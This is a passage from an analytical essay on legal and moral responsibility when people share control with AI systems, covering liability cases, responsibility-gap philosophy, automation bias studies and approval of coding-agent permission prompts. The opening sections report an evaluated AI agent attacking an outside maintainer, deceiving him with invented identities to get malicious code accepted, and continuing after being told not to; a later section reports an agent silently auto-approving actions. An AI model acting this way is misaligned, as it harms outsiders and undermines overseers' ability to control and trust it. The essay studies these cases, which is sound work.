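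The October reports show how strange it would be to look for the guilty mind in the model instead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had wrongly described its targets as simulated, often for reasons that did not support the conclusion. An employee who sincerely believed this might have a defence. The researchers then replayed the situation in a simulation, adding information that the maintainer was a real person. When they asked the model directly, it often answered that an attack would harm someone real, yet it continued attacking when it resumed the task. Such answers from a human suspect would help a prosecutor prove a guilty mind, but the model's answers prove nothing about what anyone at AISI or Anthropic knew.

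#### If the code had done damage

A civil claim would be more likely to succeed if someone had accepted the code and it had harmed the project's users. They could argue that AISI had been careless, citing its own report, which says that the institute had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its limits, and the agent had no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

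AISI could reply that it did not anticipate behaviour of this kind or severity. But as with the Law Commission's household robot, the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, and some harm to outsiders is a fairly obvious risk of giving an agent a hacking task and internet access without safeguards. AISI could also reply that evaluators commonly tested models under these conditions. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, because a whole field can be careless.

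The users could also sue Anthropic for training a model that behaved this way. Anthropic would point out that AISI had disabled the protections that come with its public models. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop both organisations from blaming the model's autonomy, though each could still blame the other. A court might then divide the fault between them, as the jury did with George McGee and Tesla.

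Such a claim depends partly on whether a simple instruction would have prevented the incident, and the October findings offer some evidence. In 25 of the simulated replays, Järviniemi and colleagues told the model that the maintainer was real and explicitly ordered it not to attack. It still attacked in three. An instruction might therefore have helped a great deal, and critics could fairly fault AISI for not giving one. But an organisation that knew these results and still relied on instructions alone would have a poor defence if the model attacked anyway and hurt someone. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added live monitoring and controls on internet access.

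A negligence claim would probably fail today because nobody suffered damage, and without a guilty mind there is probably no crime to prosecute. Philosophers might see a responsibility gap here, meaning a harm or wrong that it seems unfair to blame anyone for. The legal gap is narrower, because the organisations behind the agent had money and records and might have had to pay if the attack had worked.

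The maintainer was the only person who made a decision about the malicious code itself. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had believed the invented identities and approved the code, a human would have added it to the project. It would still be hard to call the maintainer the author of the attack, or to excuse AISI because the maintainer believed a deception to which AISI had exposed them.

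## Moral responsibility when control is shared

A court could have made AISI pay for damage without deciding that anyone there deserved blame. Moral blame is more personal than legal liability, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither control nor foresee. Some philosophers conclude that learning machines will create responsibility gaps.

### The argument for a gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

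1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine that learns or chooses for itself does harm, nobody has enough control or foresight.
3. So nobody is to blame.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduces the problem with two examples of a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers the vehicle by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. In the second, the vehicle steers itself and learns which kinds of ground are hard to cross, but it also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had recorded since landing.

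Matthias argues that a machine's operating manual normally determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so operators accept responsibility by using it as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour changes with use. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, missing an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its design makes some errors inevitable. Its makers may be able to prove that it will eventually minimise the average wait, but they cannot predict what it will do on a particular afternoon.

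Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a harder case. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rules out each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns for itself, the more they resemble the parents of a child who has left home.
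- The commanding officer would answer for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless it is possible to punish it, and that requires it to be able to suffer.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but are too young to be blamed.

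Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap they create. Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow doubts that this would last, because combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the human, and weapons that wait for permission will lose to weapons that don't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on software that labels each aircraft on the screen as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, we still have to ask who is responsible for the label.

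### Blame for an earlier choice

The first premise is too strong if it requires control at the moment of harm. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes a similar point about people who use equipment they know to be dangerous and unpredictable. They cannot excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what it would do, since their ignorance was a reason not to switch it on.

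Tracing works well for AISI, which chose to give its agents open internet access and was slow to reconsider the risk. It works less well for the lift, because installing a well-tested lift is unlike drinking before driving. If everyone took reasonable care, tracing leads back to choices that nobody should be blamed for.

This may not leave a troubling gap in responsibility. Nobody was to blame for the first accident on Mars either, and we call that bad luck. Sparrow's bombing seems different because someone, or something, apparently decided to kill those soldiers. The gap is therefore most troubling if the machine's decision really replaces the decisions of the humans behind it.

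The first premise also depends on what we mean by responsibility. Matthias mentions two meanings: being the person who should explain an action, and being a fair target of resentment or praise. Control matters much more for resentment than for explanation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability", the view that people who deploy an AI agent must answer for what it does even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

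AISI's incident report is one such answer, whether or not anyone there deserves blame. But an answer may not satisfy victims who want someone punished. Nyholm notes that John Danaher calls this unmet demand a "retribution gap".

### Who directs the work

Nyholm mainly objects to the second premise. He accepts that a self-driving car is an agent in a limited sense, since it pursues goals and follows rules. But it does not choose the destination or the traffic laws, and humans can stop it or update its software. He therefore thinks the car is collaborating with humans who are in charge.

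Nyholm compares a human who shares control with a machine to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery is the adult's idea, and the adult supervises, ready to give orders. We would hold the adult responsible, even though the child did more. To find the human responsible for a machine, Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works.

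The bank robbery makes these questions look easier than they are, because the adult wanted a robbery and got one. If a parent tells a child to rake leaves and the child throws the rake through a neighbour's window, the parent directed the raking but not the throwing. We might blame the parent for not watching, but that is a different and usually lesser fault. AISI's position was closer to this parent's, because it had set its agents a puzzle and they attacked an outsider.

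Nyholm also assumes that human supervision works. He holds the driver of a car on autopilot responsible because the driver would take over if necessary. This argument is reasonable if the driver has time to take over, but weak if the car gives a fifth of a second's warning. He accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if humans lost control of their machines, and that it can be hard to say which human is most responsible. For instance, the owner of a self-driving car chooses where it goes, while the manufacturer decides how it drives.

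That difficulty exposes a weakness in the step from the premises to the conclusion, which overlooks that blame comes in degrees. If an engineer, a manager and an operator each had some control and each was somewhat careless, nobody may deserve all the blame, but it doesn't follow that nobody deserves any.

Together these objections leave a small gap. It contains harms that the machine's users did not ask for, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen even in outline, and that happened although everyone took proper care. Most of the cases in the earlier sections fall outside it because someone was careless.

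### When a later act breaks the chain

A company may accept that it built a flawed system and still blame the human who approved the output. The best-known test of this argument comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argue that an earlier wrongdoer is no longer the cause of a harm if someone else later brings it about by a free, deliberate and informed act.

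In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into dry bracken. As the flames are dying out, another man pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire, though the first would have caused it if a breeze had revived the flames. The House of Lords applied the same idea in *R v Kennedy* (2007), where a dealer had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The dealer was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user was an informed adult who had chosen to inject.

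A hurried approval usually fails this test. Leila, the housing caseworker, has little time and sees only a name and a score. Suppose the software confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who has large debts, and Leila confirms the refusal. She intends the refusal and acts fairly freely, despite the pressure of her caseload, but she isn't informed, because she has no way to know that the debts belong to someone else. The supplier and the housing company therefore remain causes of the refusal.

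If she had the full file, noticed the mistake and refused anyway because she disliked the applicant, her act would be much more like pouring petrol on the flames.

This is a problem for a company that wants to blame its reviewer. The company would have to show that the reviewer understood what they were approving, and a system that gives reviewers a name, a number and very little time is evidence that they did not. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive would also have been acting freely but without knowing what the code was.

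An approver may still be at fault even if their click does not break the chain of causation. A doctor who could open a patient's file but prefers to sign denials in batches can be blamed for choosing not to know what is in it. The company that designed the process can also be blamed, since two parties can both cause the same harm.

A person can also remain responsible for harm that someone else later causes deliberately. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and deliberately damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because the supervisors' job was to keep the offenders under control. A company that is supposed to supervise its reviewers may likewise remain responsible for what they do on purpose.

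### Control that is worth the name

Hart and Honoré's test applies to one act at a time, whereas the idea of meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

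On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Many governments supported the principle of meaningful human control before anyone had explained exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

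Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One example of a failure of tracking is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The software was responding to the background instead of the animal, which was what its users cared about.

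In this theory, tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the officers using it are responsible, while the officers accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but no individual has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this a real responsibility gap.

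Neither condition requires a human to approve each action at the time. A commander could have meaningful control over a weapon launched hours earlier if the weapon reliably responded to the right reasons and the commander understood it. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on might have no meaningful control.

#### The soundboard agent

Yodel's sales calls tracked some human reasons much better than others. The agent answered Robert Braver's questions with unrelated clips, and an agent who wanted to answer him properly could have done so only by playing a suitable clip or speaking. But the calls tracked Yodel's reasons quite well, because each clip helped find people who might buy an alarm.

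The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. People at Yodel designed the script, knew what the software did, and could expect complaints from the people called. The calls were therefore probably under meaningful human control, mostly by managers who were not on the line, but the court still classified them as prerecorded.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it badly, so bad use is no objection to their theory. They give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander is to blame because the weapon does what the commander wants.

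#### The supervising driver

A car might keep to its lane but often fail to brake for parked vehicles. By itself, it responds to the driver's wish to stay on the road but not to the much more important wish to avoid hitting anyone. But the tracking condition applies to the human and the machine together, so an attentive driver who brakes in time makes up for the car's failure to brake. When the driver's attention drifts, tracking fails, even though the software hasn't changed.

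The driver meets the tracing condition only if they understand both the car's limits and their own role. George McGee knew that he was responsible for driving safely, but he did not meet the condition because he expected his Tesla to stop for a parked vehicle. An engineer who knows exactly when the car fails to brake also does not meet it if they regard every crash as the driver's problem.

A driver who fails the tracing condition is still legally the driver and can be careless. But the condition helps explain why putting all the blame on that person can seem unfair.

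### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. They could be the reasons of a user, a designer or a legislator. Baum and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the meaning of control depends on whose reasons the system must track.

One account of moral responsibility under shared control builds on a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. In its main example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles her messages. The agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. But by the end of the week it has turned away a disproportionate number of students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent has tracked her reasons for declining each meeting but not her commitment to supervising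 students.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has raised a deeper problem, which Baum and colleagues discuss. He argues that a system should track good reasons, not just whatever motivates its user. But some good reasons may apply to everybody. If a car slows down because hitting a child would be terrible, it responds to a reason that the driver, the manufacturer and every passer-by share. Tracking that reason doesn't establish who controls the car or who should answer for a crash.

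Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. The head of the group has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger lacks, because she supervises them. If her agent tracks that reason, it tracks her reason in particular.

The reply works well when one person with a clear role delegates a task, and those who make it accept that it limits the theory to such cases. It is less helpful for a soundboard call, in which Yodel, its client NorthStar and the agent had different roles, and the person who answered had reasons too. Someone must still decide which role matters most. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit tracks the legislators' reasons, but nobody would blame the legislators if it crashed. Tracking may show whether a system is under control, but we need to know people's roles, knowledge and choices to say who is to blame.

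### The nearest human

Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, but in practice people are often quick to blame someone, often whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

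One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

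The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a machine can make a human's mistake harder to correct. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Many American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

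Elish objects that blame stayed with these operators while control had spread to designers, managers and regulators, though she does not say that the operators did nothing wrong. The Uber test driver Rafaela Vasquez is a more recent example of blame staying with the operator.

Operators do not always become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its display could indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Operators are probably more likely to become crumple zones when an accident is public immediately and they could see that something was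 wrong.

The term is easy to apply too broadly, because almost anyone who operates a machine can say that others had more control. Applying it fairly requires comparing a person's share of the blame with what they could have done. The term fits a reviewer whose screen shows no file much better than a doctor who could have opened the file but did not.

### How people divide the blame

Elish relied on case histories, but psychologists have tested similar ideas in experiments. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car. One drove and the other could step in, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine.

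In some stories, the main driver was doing the right thing until the second driver wrongly intervened. Participants put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, so both were at fault. When one of them was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation.

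Peng Liu and Yong Du found what looks like the opposite bias in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (2022). Across four experiments with 1,045 participants, they compared crashes caused by the human in a partly automated car with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. People judged the automation and its creators more harshly than the human, and thought the victim should receive more compensation when the automation caused the crash.

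The two findings may be compatible. Liu and Du asked about crashes that one party had caused, whereas the earlier study found leniency when both the human and the machine had made mistakes. People may blame a machine more when it fails alone than when a careless human is also at fault. If so, a company can benefit from having a human nearby, even if that person makes the system no safer.

Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to Elish's claim by asking whether people make allowances for the way automation reduces a driver's ability to take over in time. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still put most of the blame on the driver. This supports the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the 2020 study does, because it compares blame with the driver's ability as well as the driver's mistakes.

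All these participants read short stories that told them who had done what. Real jurors hear weeks of conflicting evidence about who did what, as well as evidence about the manufacturer's conduct. The *Benavides* jury put most of the fault on the driver, as these studies might suggest, but it still assigned a third to Tesla.

People also judge professionals by whether they agreed with a machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed diagnosis. In the version about a brain bleed, the radiologist always made the same mistake, but 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50.0% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it.

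It is reasonable to think worse of someone who ignores a good warning, but the quality of a warning depends on how often the system is wrong. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A radiologist who expects jurors not to hear such figures has a reason to go along with the AI even when it seems mistaken. The threat of blame should encourage people to use their own judgement, but it could instead leave them with less real control.

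## Measuring how much the human contributes

A radiologist who has started going along with the AI still signs every report, so a hospital cannot tell from the signatures how much the radiologist adds. EU regulators ask whether a reviewer has any actual influence on the result. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018), proposes measuring that influence by how much uncertainty about the final action remains once we know the machine's output.

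Their measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has much less, because we can nearly always guess the result. Entropy, written H, is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

When a machine makes a recommendation and a human makes the final choice, the human's share is:

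Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before we know the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left once we know it. In the general version of the formula, Y also includes everything the machine measured and inferred. The share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the action, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict the action at all.

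Suppose software recommends approving half of a bank's loan applications and refusing the other half, and a reviewer, Tomas, reverses the recommendation at random in 2% of cases. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so H(Z) is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, we can be 98% sure of the decision. The remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, so Tomas's share is about 0.14. If he reverses 20% of the recommendations, his share is about 0.72. The share is much larger than the reversal rate because he might reverse any recommendation, which makes every decision less certain.

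### Influence without judgement

The table compares Tomas with other reviewers of the same software. It assumes that the software is wrong in 2% of cases, equally often in each direction.

| What the reviewer does | Recommendations reversed | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0 |
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 2% | 0.14 |
| Reverses 2% at random | 2% | 0.14 |
| Reverses 20% at random | 20% | 0.72 |
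| Tosses a coin for each application | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

A reviewer who decides by coin toss gets the highest possible score, while one who corrects every mistake scores no higher than one who makes the same number of changes at random. The measure captures influence, not judgement. It also misses some influence. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what is recommended changes every decision but scores 0, because we can still predict each decision from the recommendation.

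It also works badly when the machine always recommends the same thing. For Leila, the housing caseworker, the software recommends refusal in every case. Its recommendation therefore provides no information about her decision, and she would score 1 even if she reversed only one case in a thousand.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure causal contribution, not wisdom. When they apply the formula to an autonomous weapon, they assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and trusts it accordingly. For that operator, a high share reflects useful information that the machine lacks. They calculate that the operator's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, even though the operator has the final say on every target. This is a good reason to doubt that having the final say guarantees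 much control.

In their model, it also makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it. This is true of an operator who always acts when they should, but less likely to be true of one who is tired or busy, because doing nothing keeps the first weapon from firing and lets the second one fire.

### When people make the results worse

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did in a laboratory experiment. Sixty students played factory inspectors and used the height of a rectangle to decide whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. For half the students, the heights overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student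 worked with both a good machine and a poor one.

The students' shares were mostly close to the predictions. The main exception was the group with the harder task and the good machine, which classified 87% of items correctly. These students' ideal share was 12%, but their actual share was 46% because they trusted their own judgment too much. They were worse at telling good items from bad than the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light.

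Other experiments have found the same problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of them and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises how the result depended on which was better alone. Combining the two gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was.

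*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers newer studies of generative AI that AI agents found and read. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than the better of the person or the AI working alone, though only 171 of the results included a test of the AI by itself. The results varied greatly between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The averages are also of little use for judging rare, serious errors, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

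### Judging a single decision

The formula needs many similar decisions, but a court usually has to examine just one. Douer and Meyer (2023) accept in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that nobody can calculate entropy from a single event, so they offer two other measures. The first estimates how far the person's own information, as opposed to the machine's, should have shaped their view of the situation. The second scores how reasonable their action was, given what they knew. The best available action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

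The second score comes closer to measuring judgement, because a coin-tosser would score badly whenever the coin picked the worse option. But someone has to put a number on how bad each outcome is. For the radiologist, that means deciding how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed brain bleed. Two experts could disagree about that and reach opposite conclusions about the same radiologist.

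### What an override rate can show

Most organisations would find it easier to count how often reviewers overrule the machine. This rate doesn't show whether anyone read the files, even when it is close to zero and looks like rubber-stamping. The refusal rates of banks that use SCHUFA's scores have the same limitation.

Leila could also go a day without overriding the software by chance. Suppose she sees 300 applicants a day, the software is wrong about 1% of them, and she catches every error. The probability that she overrides nothing on a given day is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so this would happen roughly once a month.

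An auditor can learn more by planting errors. If Leila catches half of all errors, she has about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of missing ten planted ones in a row. If she missed all ten, the auditor could be fairly sure that she catches far fewer than half. She might still catch one in five, since a reviewer that good would miss all ten about 11% of the time.

Ten planted cases can be better evidence than 300 ordinary ones because the auditor knows the right answers. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, a reviewer who is barely paying attention may pass the test.

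A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careful either. A company that expects regulators to count overrides could tell its staff to reverse a few cases each day, which would raise both the override rate and Douer and Meyer's score without anyone reading a file. Review times, such as those in Cigna's spreadsheets, can show that a reviewer had no time to read the file, but a longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

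### Doctors with bad advice

Researchers who study automation bias also plant errors. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from about 80% to about 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the AI was fictional, and it was wrong on 30% of the later cases. Radiologists who used a tool that unreliable every day would probably learn to distrust it.

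A more recent trial tested whether training helps. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. For the physicians' leading diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

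The newsletter attributes this drop to "AI exposure", but both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the harm done by bad advice, not whether doctors are better off without AI. The results suggest that a course and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough protection, although 44 people and six invented cases are a small basis for a general conclusion.

Some of those physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. A stricter way to measure automation bias is to record people's judgements before they see the advice, then count how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, traces this approach to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

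Better machines can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

Studies do not always find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. People who earn more by finishing faster have little reason to check a suggestion. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Where experts did show bias in their own work, the evidence was much weaker.

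Evidence from a working clinic supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did little copying, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

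### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who use coding agents may face the same kind of choice dozens of times a day. Before running a command, an agent shows a permission prompt, which the user approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

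The 97% figure proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. The difference between prompts and plans is more informative because it shows that users object when they have something substantial to judge. But users can also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with.

Anthropic therefore ran a kind of planted-error test. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto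 mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, much like the online workers in the studies of automation bias. Developers checking commands on their own code might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a result that favours its product. It does not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in this test, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

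The testers added little to the automatic reviewer. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might look harder at a prompt if they saw only a few, so this is not a fair test of a human who reviews just the difficult cases. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

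By the time auto mode became the default in August 2026, many users had already stopped approving each step, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The coding company Cursor has made a similar automatic reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

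Users who approve less may still supervise in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although not every interruption is a correction. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

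Independent data also show a lot of human influence outside permission prompts. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding sessions from developers who chose to share them. Based on an AI model's labels, users in the Claude Code sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same whether or not the agent had written nearly all the code.

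Despite all this feedback, the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of it, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote everything. Different people working on different projects may account for some of that gap. But users can easily see that a button doesn't work and complain, while a security flaw may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Approval records may also overstate what people did. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. It found that Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one test, the automatic reviewer approved the creation of an email draft. A company that offers such records as proof of human review would first have to show which approvals came from a person.

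## Designing human control that is more than nominal

Complete records of every button its agents pressed would not have helped Yodel, because its calls would still have opened with a recorded voice. Anyone who wants human control to change the legal position has to find out what the rule depends on before deciding what a person should do.

### Five requirements

For a company or public body that puts an AI system to use, the cases suggest five requirements:

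1. Put the human at the feature the rule depends on. In *Glasser*, one click was enough because the rule was about how a call started. The same click would not have made a recorded voice live.
2. Give reviewers the reasons for each recommendation, time to consider them, the competence to judge them and the authority to change the result. Cigna's doctors had the authority but allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial.
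3. Fix in advance when control passes from the machine to a person, and leave that person time to use it. Rafaela Vasquez took the wheel of the Uber test car 0.02 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg.
4. Record who or what took each step. Tesla's remote staff can advise a car or drive it, and after a crash only the logs may show which they were doing.
5. Keep liability with the organisation, so that the reviewer isn't there to absorb the blame. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

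Starting with the rule sometimes shows that no reviewer can help. The delivery company needed a permit because nobody was aboard its cart, and it would still have needed one if it had hired ten more people like Priya to watch the crossing.

### Four accounts of oversight

Four sources cover parts of this list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the philosophical conditions of tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can aim for. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as hiring software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives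 guidance on AI agents.

| Requirement | Sterz and colleagues | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Article 14 | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
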